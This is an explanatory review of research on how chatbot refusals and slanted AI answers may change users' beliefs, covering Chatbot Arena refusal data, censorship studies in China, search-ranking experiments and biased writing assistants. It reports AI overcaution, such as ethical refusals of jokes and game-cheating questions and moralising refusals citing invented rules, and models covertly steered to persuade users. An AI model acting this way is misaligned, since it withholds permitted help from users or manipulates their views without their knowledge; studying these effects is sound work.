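Users seem to mind refusals on ethical grounds more than refusals due to a technical limit. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people enter a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch trained a language model to sort the replies into types, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

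Ordinary replies won 36 percent of their comparisons with another model's reply. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as a lack of live data, won 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, ethical refusals won 4 percent. Many comparisons ended in a tie. Overall, ethical refusals tied 41 percent of theirs and lost 51 percent.

Some of this resentment may be a reaction to excessive caution. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 30 percent of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters chose the refusal 11 percent of the time when the filter had flagged the prompt, compared with 7 percent otherwise. They also preferred longer refusals and those that engaged with the request.

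These votes are more realistic than ratings from people assigned roles, because the voters chose their own prompts. But the votes can't show how a refusal affects someone's knowledge or beliefs, because the voter also sees the other model's reply, which often contains what the refusal left out.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, come closer to studying behaviour. They used data from the same site, by then called LMArena, to model which chatbots people choose and whether they make risky requests at all when some chatbots will refuse. In their model, strict rules at the leading companies allow weaker open-source systems to compete for risky requests. This fits the idea that people take their requests elsewhere, but the study inferred it from votes on paired replies and did not follow individual users after a refusal.

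The tone of ethical refusals may partly explain why users dislike them. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language chatbots use to decline "unsafe" requests. The refusals tend to open with an apology and then give moral advice about what is "important" and "not appropriate". If any part of a refusal affects a person's sense of what others accept, it is probably this advice, because it states an objection that a bare "I can't help with that" leaves the user to guess. Zappavigna did not study how users react, so it remains unclear whether they accept the judgement, ignore it or resent it.

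Interviews suggest that a refusal can cause shame and a loss of trust. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, such as therapists, about refusals in mental health conversations. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user felt ashamed when a chatbot told her that she had brought up something inappropriate. Another mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it didn't give medical advice. He no longer felt that it was on his side, and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared.

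Two other users drew opposite conclusions about who was at fault. One was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had done the right thing. The other asked about ritual uses of a prayer and was told "I can't break curses for you". This user found the chatbot's deflections insulting, blamed its Western assumptions, and gave no sign of coming to see the practice as improper. The same user switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused requests.

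Experience may also change which refusals people prefer. The user who had felt ashamed said that gentle redirections could feel kinder to newcomers, but that she had come to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least recognise them. This one person's view differs from the pattern in Zheng and colleagues' ratings, which people gave after a single reply.

Tang and colleagues' sample is small and self-selected, and only 13 of the surveyed users had received a refusal. People who confide in a chatbot about grief or illness may also take a refusal more personally than people who ask about tax policy. Reactions were also mixed. Users rated the psychological impact of refusals in example scenarios at an average of 3.64 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), just on the harmful side of neutral. The professionals' average was 4.07.

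### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measured whether a refusal changed people's beliefs or made a view seem less acceptable. They also didn't track whether people searched for the answer afterwards or became less willing to voice the view. One user's move to Gemini is anecdotal evidence that people keep searching, and another's worry about his information is at most a hint that they become less willing to speak.

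No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to receive chatbot refusals and then measured any of these outcomes. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence for or against the claim that refusals narrow what users find thinkable. Strong dissatisfaction with refusals does not settle the matter, because an annoyed user might dismiss the chatbot's judgement and look the answer up, or might give up on the question.

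Researchers have measured such outcomes in chatbot experiments on other subjects. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) tracked opinion change in 83 people. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those with a balanced chatbot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,982 people reported after a conversation how willing they were to discuss politics with others. Those who had talked to an agreeable chatbot from their own political side were the most willing.

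*Tailored to you* (2026) measured perceived acceptability over a longer period, by asking people before and after a long-running study whether it is generally acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. By the end, participants in one of the personalised conditions agreed less than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations. Researchers could use a similar question to measure how acceptable people think it is to hold a political view.

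### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would give people a chatbot to use for several weeks and randomly vary how it handles a few contested political requests. Suppose that one of them asks for the best case against rent control. The four groups would receive different replies:

| Group | The chatbot's reply |
|---|---|
| Answer | Makes the best case against rent control |
| Bare refusal | Declines in one sentence, without a reason |
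| Explained refusal | Declines, and says that such arguments could harm vulnerable tenants |
| Both-sides answer | Gives the main arguments for and against, without a verdict |

Participants would make perhaps two such requests a week, along with their own questions, which the chatbot would answer normally for everyone. That is probably more than most people would make unprompted, so the result would be closer to an upper estimate of the effect in ordinary life. Participants would also need to be able to use search engines and other chatbots, as real users can.

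Comparing the two kinds of refusal would reveal the most about social pressure. Neither group gets any arguments from the chatbot, so if opposition to rent control seems less respectable after the explained refusal than after the bare one, the stated reason must be responsible. Comparing a bare refusal with an answer is harder to interpret, because the refusal both withholds information and suggests disapproval. A fifth group shown a technical error message would help separate these effects, because an error withholds the same information without implying anything about the request.

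The researchers would survey participants before the experiment, at its end and a month later. The surveys would measure participants' attitudes and factual beliefs, which positions and arguments they know, and what they think others accept. With participants' consent, a browser extension could also record whether they looked up the topic after a refusal. To test willingness to speak, the researchers could invite all participants to post their opinions in a discussion with each other, and record who did.

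Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning that if an effect of a given size exists, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They also usually test at the 5 percent level, so that when there is no effect, they wrongly report one only 5 percent of the time. For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

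n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size in SD, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The numerator is about 15.7. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD, the experiment needs 15.7 / 0.04, or about 390 people per group. For 0.1 SD it needs 15.7 / 0.01, or about 1,570 per group, which makes nearly 6,300 across the four groups. By the same formula, an experiment with groups of 120, like those of Nahar and colleagues, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.36 SD or more.

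No individual would notice an effect of 0.1 SD, but across millions of users it could matter for the Overton window.

If a fifth of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,960 people per group to finish with 1,570. Adjusting for the opinions people gave in the survey at the start would reduce the number needed. If answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

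Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. Comparing each of the other three groups with the answer group on four survey outcomes takes 12 tests. If refusals and both-sides answers had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one came out significant. The researchers could apply a stricter threshold to every test, but detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would then require about 2,750 people per group, before any reduction from the first survey. Naming one main outcome and one main comparison in advance would require fewer people. The best candidates are people's sense of what others accept for the outcome, and an explained refusal versus a bare one for the comparison.

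A null result would also be useful. With 1,570 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.07 standard deviations, so an estimate near zero would rule out all but very small average effects at the level of exposure tested.

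## By what routes could repeated refusals change what seems thinkable?

No experiment has linked chatbot refusals to beliefs, so the best guide is research on other ways of keeping information from people, such as internet censorship and biased search results. It suggests five routes by which refusals could change what seems thinkable. Users may not realise that anything is missing, or may realise it but not bother to look elsewhere. They may take a refusal as a sign that a view is disreputable. They may never learn the words for something they have experienced. Or the refusal may backfire and prompt them to look for what the chatbot withheld.

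### Not knowing that something is missing

People can't look for an argument they have never heard of, and they tend not to adjust their conclusions for what is missing. In laboratory experiments by the economist Benjamin Enke, many participants who saw only a selected part of the evidence drew conclusions as if they had seen all of it. If chatbot users do the same, an answer that leaves out a position without saying so will move their opinions towards the positions it includes.

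The closest evidence on invisible selection comes from search engines. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported the best-known experiments in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), which Epstein (2023) submitted with his testimony to the US Senate. In one experiment, 2,100 Americans used a mock search engine to read about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in a past Australian election. One group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixed order. To disguise the bias, the researchers moved a page favouring the other candidate into third place.

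After one search, averaging about five minutes, the number of people who said they would vote for the favoured candidate had grown by 37.1 percent. This doesn't mean that 37 percent of participants changed their minds. Of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups, 701 chose the favoured candidate before searching and 961 did so afterwards:

(961 − 701) / 701 = 37.1%

The favoured candidate gained 260 supporters among the 1,400 people in those groups, a rise of 18.6 percentage points. Only 120 of the 1,400 (8.6 percent) showed any sign of noticing the bias, and noticing it did not protect them. The candidate's support grew by 45.0 percent among those who noticed and 36.3 percent among those who didn't. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may even strengthen the effect, but with so few people noticing, the difference could easily be due to chance.

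The participants knew almost nothing about Gillard or Abbott beforehand. Epstein and Robertson repeated the experiment with 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. These voters knew the candidates well, and support for the favoured candidate grew by only 10.6 percent. If each of the three candidates started with about a third of the votes, that is a gain of three or four percentage points.

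Later experiments extended the finding to political and social issues. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) recruited people without strong opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of sexual orientation. Support for the view the search results favoured grew by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent respectively. Epstein and Li collected these data in 2016. They surveyed people only straight after the search, so the shifts may not have lasted. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) found no evidence of systematic opinion change among people who already held strong views.

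A separate research group found that the order of search results may not matter by itself. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues showed 364 people ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist. Every list had equal numbers of results for and against, and only the order varied. Most participants changed their opinion at least slightly, but by similar amounts whatever the order. They tended to move towards whichever side they had read more of (a correlation of 0.34), but they chose what to click on, so this doesn't prove that the reading changed their minds. Epstein and Li count this study as a replication of their effect, but its results suggest a different cause. Rankings may matter mainly because they keep people from reading some pages at all, in which case leaving a position out should have a larger effect than putting it last.

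A chatbot's answer has no second page of results, so these experiments may understate the effect of an omission. The closest equivalent on a search engine is the short answer that appears above the results. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that some users adopted such an answer's position on subjects like school uniforms, along with its way of weighing the question. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein and Li, 2022) found that undecided voters clicked on fewer results when they saw a similar answer, and that their opinions shifted further if it shared the results' bias.

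An open refusal fits this route only in part, because users can see that the chatbot has withheld something, but not what. A tenant whose chatbot refuses to give the case against rent control knows that such a case exists, but may not guess that it includes a claim about how many homes get built. Partial answers and silent omissions, such as DeepSeek's, fit the route much better.

### The effort of looking elsewhere

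Even people who know that information is missing may not look for it. In China, people can often get round censorship but mostly don't. The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides the government's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, which the government mostly directs at journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to get. The standard example is the Great Firewall, which anyone with a virtual private network (VPN) can get past. Flooding buries information under distractions, including an estimated 448 million social media posts a year by government workers.

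Most Chinese citizens experience friction and flooding rather than fear. In a survey Roberts describes, only half of urban internet users knew the firewall existed. Other surveys found that 3 to 5 percent of urban residents used a VPN. When researchers asked people who knew about VPNs why they didn't use one, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother. Very few said they were afraid. Roberts compares friction to a regressive tax, because people with money, education and an interest in politics will get around it while others go without the information. She therefore predicts that small obstacles will greatly reduce how many people see a piece of information, even though it is still possible to get.

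An experiment in Beijing tested what happens when students can bypass internet censorship. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019), Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities in late 2015. They set aside 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship. They randomly gave two thirds of the others 18 months' free use of a fast, reliable tool worth $25 a month. The tool logged the foreign websites these students visited, as disclosed in the user agreement.

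A random two thirds of the students, some with the tool and some without, also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, newsletters introduced them to blocked news sites and explained that the sites often covered sensitive events differently. Over the next two months, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

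Free access alone changed very little. Only 55 percent of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it. Ignored messages from the researchers don't explain the low rate, because 86 percent of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Regular users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, especially Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5 percent of them read foreign news regularly. Their political attitudes stayed close to those of students without the tool.

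Encouragement made a difference only once the quizzes began. Students with the tool then started reading the *New York Times*, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. The increase averaged 3.4 minutes a week across everyone who had received both the tool and encouragement, including those who never activated the tool. For comparison, the newspaper's paying American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on its site. The students also read more when there was more to learn, and in the week the Panama Papers story broke, their reading time was 157 percent above its average.

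By the end of the experiment, these students differed from the others in several ways:

| Outcome | Students with access and encouragement, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Seven questions on censored news | About 0.9 more correct answers |
| Trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | 1.58 points lower |
| Forecast of China's growth in 2017 | 0.90 percentage points lower |
| Plans to apply to graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points more common |
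| Taking part in protests | No difference |

Chen and Yang also combined these and other outcomes into a single ranking of all the students. The median student with access and encouragement rose from the 47th percentile to the 55th. Students who received the encouragement without the tool hardly differed from those who received neither, so the newsletters and quizzes alone did not cause the changes. About a quarter of the students dropped out before the last survey, but at similar rates in every group.

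These students came mostly from one elite university. Not all the changes made them better informed. For example, their forecasts of US growth became less accurate. The information also spread slowly. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang calculate that this is too little to inform the whole student population.

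The newsletters told the students where to find foreign news, but the students didn't respond. Many had assumed it would add little to what they already knew. A small payment got them to read it for themselves, and they then trusted it more and valued it more highly. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yang drew the lesson that opponents of censorship "need to tell people where to look," but that alone wasn't enough for these students.

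Getting round a chatbot's refusal takes much less effort than getting past a firewall. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two published pieces about AI in the Gaza war. Copilot refused, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised them. People who ask such a question have also shown an interest that most of the Beijing students lacked, so they should be more willing to try again. The risk is greater for people whose employer or country gives them only one chatbot, a case El Touny raises, and for people who are only mildly curious. Someone who wonders about the case against rent control may decide after a refusal that it isn't worth pursuing. Like the students, that person may be underestimating what there is to learn.

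Fear mostly doesn't apply to chatbot refusals, because nobody punishes a user for asking another chatbot. Flooding is a closer parallel, because when a chatbot declines a request but offers something related, the user may find the substitute just good enough to stop searching.

### What a refusal implies about other people

If a chatbot calls a request harmful, the user may infer that most respectable people would agree. The user may then keep the opinion behind the request but become less willing to voice it.

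Psychologists use the term "perceived norms" for beliefs about what other people do or approve of, and there is good evidence that public institutions can shift them. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change.

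Perceived norms can also affect behaviour. Shortly before the 2016 US election, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin told some participants that Donald Trump was almost certain to win their state. This made them more willing to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration group when other people might learn of it, but not when it was secret, so the news seems to have changed what they felt able to admit.

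Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, explained in 1974 how such effects might grow. In her theory, the spiral of silence, people fear isolation and constantly estimate which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their view is losing ground say less. Their silence makes the view look rarer than it is, so others who share it also fall silent. She tested this partly by asking people whether they would discuss a controversial subject with a stranger on a long train journey.

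Later studies found a much weaker effect than the theory suggests. In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 surveys and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. In 2018 Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.10, which explains about 1 percent of the variation in willingness to speak. The correlation was stronger, about 0.34, when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected their own lives. Most of this evidence is correlational, so part of the relationship could come from outspoken people assuming that others agree with them.

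A conversation with a chatbot is private, so users have no audience to fear. A refusal could start a spiral of silence only if it changed users' sense of public opinion and they then kept quiet around other people. A refusal is weaker evidence about public opinion than a court ruling or an election. Users may blame the company's lawyers or a software fault, just as Roberts says many Chinese users may mistake censorship for an internet error. But a chatbot can sound authoritative when it gives a moral reason, even if it has invented the rule it cites. A user who believes the reason could mistake one company's caution for a consensus. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts told Farrell that visible censorship can chill speech as well as provoke people.

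### Missing words

The philosopher Miranda Fricker described a deeper kind of gap, hermeneutical injustice, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when society lacks the concepts to make sense of an important part of a person's experience because people like them have had little say in which concepts it develops. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. Wood had no name for what he had done, and when she applied for unemployment benefit she could only say that she had left for personal reasons. The authorities turned her down. A group of women who took up her case chose the term "sexual harassment", which let others recognise and report the same experience.

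Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed applied Fricker's idea to generative AI in 2024. They argue that models can misinterpret experiences that are rare in their training data, and that unequal access to information, for example between languages, can leave some people without the means to understand their own situation. Refusals could add to this problem. Suppose a young employee describes a manager's behaviour to a chatbot without knowing the term for it, and a filter blocks the message because it mentions sex. The employee then doesn't learn the term, which would have led them to legal advice and other people's stories.

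This route would most harm people who can describe an experience but can't name it. Switching to a search engine helps them less than other users, because they don't know what to search for. But a chatbot that does answer may help them more than a search engine would, since it can work from a long description in ordinary words.

The evidence for this route is mostly historical cases like Wood's, and nobody appears to have tested whether refusals leave people without concepts they need. Bink and colleagues found that people adopted an answer's way of weighing a question, so a single answer can affect the terms in which people think. Chen and Yang's encouraged students were also 42.4 percent more likely to have heard of protests such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement, but learning that an event happened is different from acquiring a concept. Fricker's critics argue that marginalised groups often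 have their own words, which the rest of society ignores. A chatbot's refusal wouldn't take those words away from people already in such a group, so the main risk is to people who haven't found one yet.

### When refusals backfire

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm used the term reactance for the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away. His theory predicts that a refusal will make people want the forbidden answer more, and perhaps like the forbidden view more too. Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold tested a version of this in 1973 by telling students that someone had censored a speech they expected to hear. The students became keener to hear the speech, and some moved towards the speaker's position without hearing it. In Roberts's online experiments, people who experienced censorship became less supportive of government censorship.

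Censorship can also backfire without making anyone angry. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Roberts and William Hobbs found that the number of people using it in mainland China fell by nearly half. Those who wanted to keep using it needed a VPN, and Roberts believes people downloaded millions of them. The same VPNs gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and blocked Wikipedia pages. The new users soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to censored political material, according to Shorenstein APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect.

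A crisis can have a similar effect. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people who were following the pandemic closely also came across unrelated sensitive subjects. When some of Chen and Yang's students realised in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, they spent significantly more time reading it.

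In a search experiment, *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) gave people with strong opinions biased results on a debated topic, and 19 percent abandoned the search. The researchers suspect a backfire effect, although some participants may just have lost interest.

Chatbot refusals meet some of the conditions for backfire because they are visible and often irritating, and users face no penalty for going elsewhere. But most people rarely ask for contested political material, so a refusal seldom disrupts a habit as the Instagram block did. A gateway effect is more likely if a company suddenly restricts something people use every day, such as help with fiction about violence. A novelist who moves to an unrestricted model for that reason will then have it available for political questions too. The novelist could then explore a wider range of views, but the new model may have its own slant.

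### Which route to expect

The same refusal can affect people differently. A landlord who campaigns against rent control will probably be annoyed if a chatbot won't give the arguments against it, while a tenant who was only curious may drop the subject. The table shows when each route should matter most and what outcome a survey would need to measure.

| Route | Should dominate when | Outcome most likely to change |
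|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed gap | The answer looks complete and the user knows little about the subject | Attitude, and the positions and arguments the user knows |
| Effort | The user sees the refusal but is only mildly curious, or has no other chatbot to hand | Positions and arguments the user knows |
| Disrepute | The refusal gives a moral reason and the user is unsure what others think | Sense of what others accept |
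| Missing words | The user can describe an experience but not name it | Concepts the user has for the experience |
| Backfire | The refusal interrupts a habit or a strong interest, and alternatives are easy to reach | Positions and arguments the user knows, which increase |

Repetition should strengthen some of these routes more than others. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, which covers a line of research that Epstein and Li describe as their own, reports that opinions shift further as people see more content with the same bias. Slanted answers could add up this way because each one gives the user something new to absorb. A refusal offers at most a reason, so repeated refusals are more likely to work by changing habits, with users either dropping a subject or taking their questions to another chatbot. People who badly want an answer and know where to get one will probably switch, while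 those with only a passing interest are more likely to stop asking.

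## Do slanted answers shift opinions when the user did not ask for an argument?

A person who asks a chatbot about a strike from a century ago usually wants facts, but the way the chatbot tells the story can still affect what that person thinks of strikes today. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* by giving 1,912 Americans short summaries of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for six days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

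Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, writing in its default style as a "historian and teacher". Two other groups read GPT-4o summaries with a liberal or conservative framing, which the researchers produced by giving the model a set of political opinions to adopt. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

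| GPT-4o summary | Average opinion, compared with Wikipedia readers | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.10 points more liberal | 0.14 |
| Liberal framing | 0.21 points more liberal | 0.28 |
| Conservative framing | 0.11 points more conservative | 0.13 |

The default summaries matter most here, because nobody had asked GPT-4o to favour a side. But the evidence for their effect is fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. The smaller group sizes could explain that, but a further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the sample as a whole. The liberal framing had a more consistent effect, moving all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on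 conservatives.

The experiment estimates the effect of switching from Wikipedia to a chatbot, as a student might do when looking things up. It can't establish which text was neutral. If Wikipedia's accounts lean slightly conservative, a neutral chatbot summary could have produced the same gap. The two sources may also differ in clarity or detail as well as in politics.

Both events were also left-wing protests, so a sympathetic account of the people involved would tend to sound liberal. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, but they did not test those summaries on readers.

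### Built-in and added slant

Any slant in GPT-4o's default summaries was built in by its training, while the researchers added the slant in the other two versions. An added slant usually comes from a hidden instruction. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025; since updated with newer models) compared three models before and after the stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The models' answers to questions about US policy were mostly close to the political centre before that stage and close to those of strong Democrats after it.

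A company's own system prompt blurs the distinction, because users experience it as part of the chatbot but the company can change it overnight. Shu and colleagues give the example of Grok, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims.

Most experiments test a slant that researchers add, partly because they can give the same model two opposite instructions and keep almost everything else the same. No version of GPT-4o differs only in lacking its built-in slant, so researchers who study that slant have to compare the model with something else, such as Wikipedia or no conversation.

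Built-in slants also have weaker effects, so detecting them takes more participants. The default summaries in Shu and colleagues' study had an effect of 0.14 SD, which takes about 800 people per group to detect with 80 percent power. Their liberal framing had an effect of 0.28 SD, which takes about 200 per group.

The slant in an experiment can be much stronger than the slant in chatbots' replies to real users' questions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 86 percent of the complete sentences that the writing assistant suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. They deliberately used a strong slant to find out what was possible. When Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 political questions from real ChatGPT users to five newer models, a panel of AI judges rated between 64 and 80 percent of each model's replies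 as neutral. Mistral Large 3 had the strongest lean, with 30 percent of its replies rated liberal and 6 percent conservative. The judges often disagreed with each other, so these ratings are approximate.

A built-in slant need not favour the left or the right. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models, using neutral prompts to have them write about 107 propositions from Sweden's 2026 election. GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of them. Grok wrote mostly in favour of 50 and DeepSeek mostly in favour of 38, even though the propositions pointed in different political directions. No model wrote mostly against any of them. These results may partly reflect how the researchers chose and worded the propositions, but they could also mean some models tend to support whatever proposal a user mentions.

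Experiments that add a slant to a chatbot's answers are therefore better evidence of what a company or government could do on purpose than of what chatbots do by default.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch and colleagues coined the term "latent persuasion" for the influence a model can have just by making some opinions easier to express than others. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 for how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made GPT-3 argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

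In a survey after the task, 45 percent of participants who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group, an effect of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved people 0.19 SD the other way.

The assistants shifted what people wrote by about 0.5 SD, much more than they shifted people's opinions. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly expressed more of the assistant's opinion. But the effect was still 0.34 SD among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts. A slanted writing assistant may therefore distort what people say in public more than what they believe. Readers see only the posts, so their sense of what others accept could shift even if few writers change their minds.

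Several of the same researchers followed this up in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), a study of 2,582 people led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, the people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone. Even if the SD were as large as 1.25 points, that difference would be nearly 0.4 SD, about twice the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found.

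The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. These people chose not to accept any, so they might differ from the control group in other ways. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's view, and the comparison would understate how much their opinions shifted.

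The suggestions had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from their own words, or have the assistant's arguments fresher in mind. Reading a chatbot's answer is more like reading the list than writing with the assistant, so the half-point shift probably overstates the effect of an ordinary answer. It is a better estimate of the effect of drafting an essay or a letter with a chatbot's help.

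The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not move. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested an unrequested argument that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution.

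### Conversations and summaries with an added slant

A chatbot can also take a side through what it emphasises. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to chat with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a control group used the same model without a political instruction. One instruction told the model to respond as a "radical left U.S. Democrat", according to Petrova (2025) in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*.

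In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. About 81 percent of their opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6 percent of participants sought the chatbot's opinion. On the topics liberals usually support, people in both parties who talked to the conservative version of the chatbot became less supportive than the control group. Their odds of a more conservative shift were about four times those of the control group.

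The liberal version had no more effect on those topics than the control model, because the control model also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. A built-in slant could have caused that shift. But Fisher and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation, so people may have liked the policies more once they knew what they were. The control model had taken no position on 76 percent of the questions in a standard political quiz, so if a slant did cause the shift, a chatbot can influence people's opinions while mostly declining to give its own.

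In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, and the chatbot commented on their first attempt. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education. Nearly half of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, so some of the influence came from advice they had requested.

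The three versions used similar persuasion techniques in the budget task but framed the choices differently. The conservative one used the phrase "the safety of our citizens", and the liberal one used "a more equitable society". Neither phrase is a factual claim that a user could check.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing. They had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots, which gave the same budget information but framed it in favour of cuts, in favour of increases or neutrally. Compared with the neutral group, people moved towards the position their chatbot favoured. However, a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts held more firmly to their original position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked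 to the one favouring increases. The researchers had recruited 514 people and excluded 178 who did not complete the study properly. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to be excluded, the remaining groups may not be comparable.

A slanted summary can shift attitudes without any conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Compared with people who saw no AI summary, those whose summary stressed benefits had attitudes 0.25 SD more favourable, and those whose summary stressed harms had attitudes 0.27 SD less favourable. Only the summaries stressing harms significantly changed support for related policies. The summaries stressing benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic. The attitude shifts are close to the 0.28 SD that Shu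 and colleagues found for their liberal framing, which suggests a short, deliberately slanted text can move the average reader by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Chatbots without an added slant

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of built-in slant, conducted while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential race. In it, 695 registered voters discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, none of which had been told to persuade anyone. A control group of 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead.

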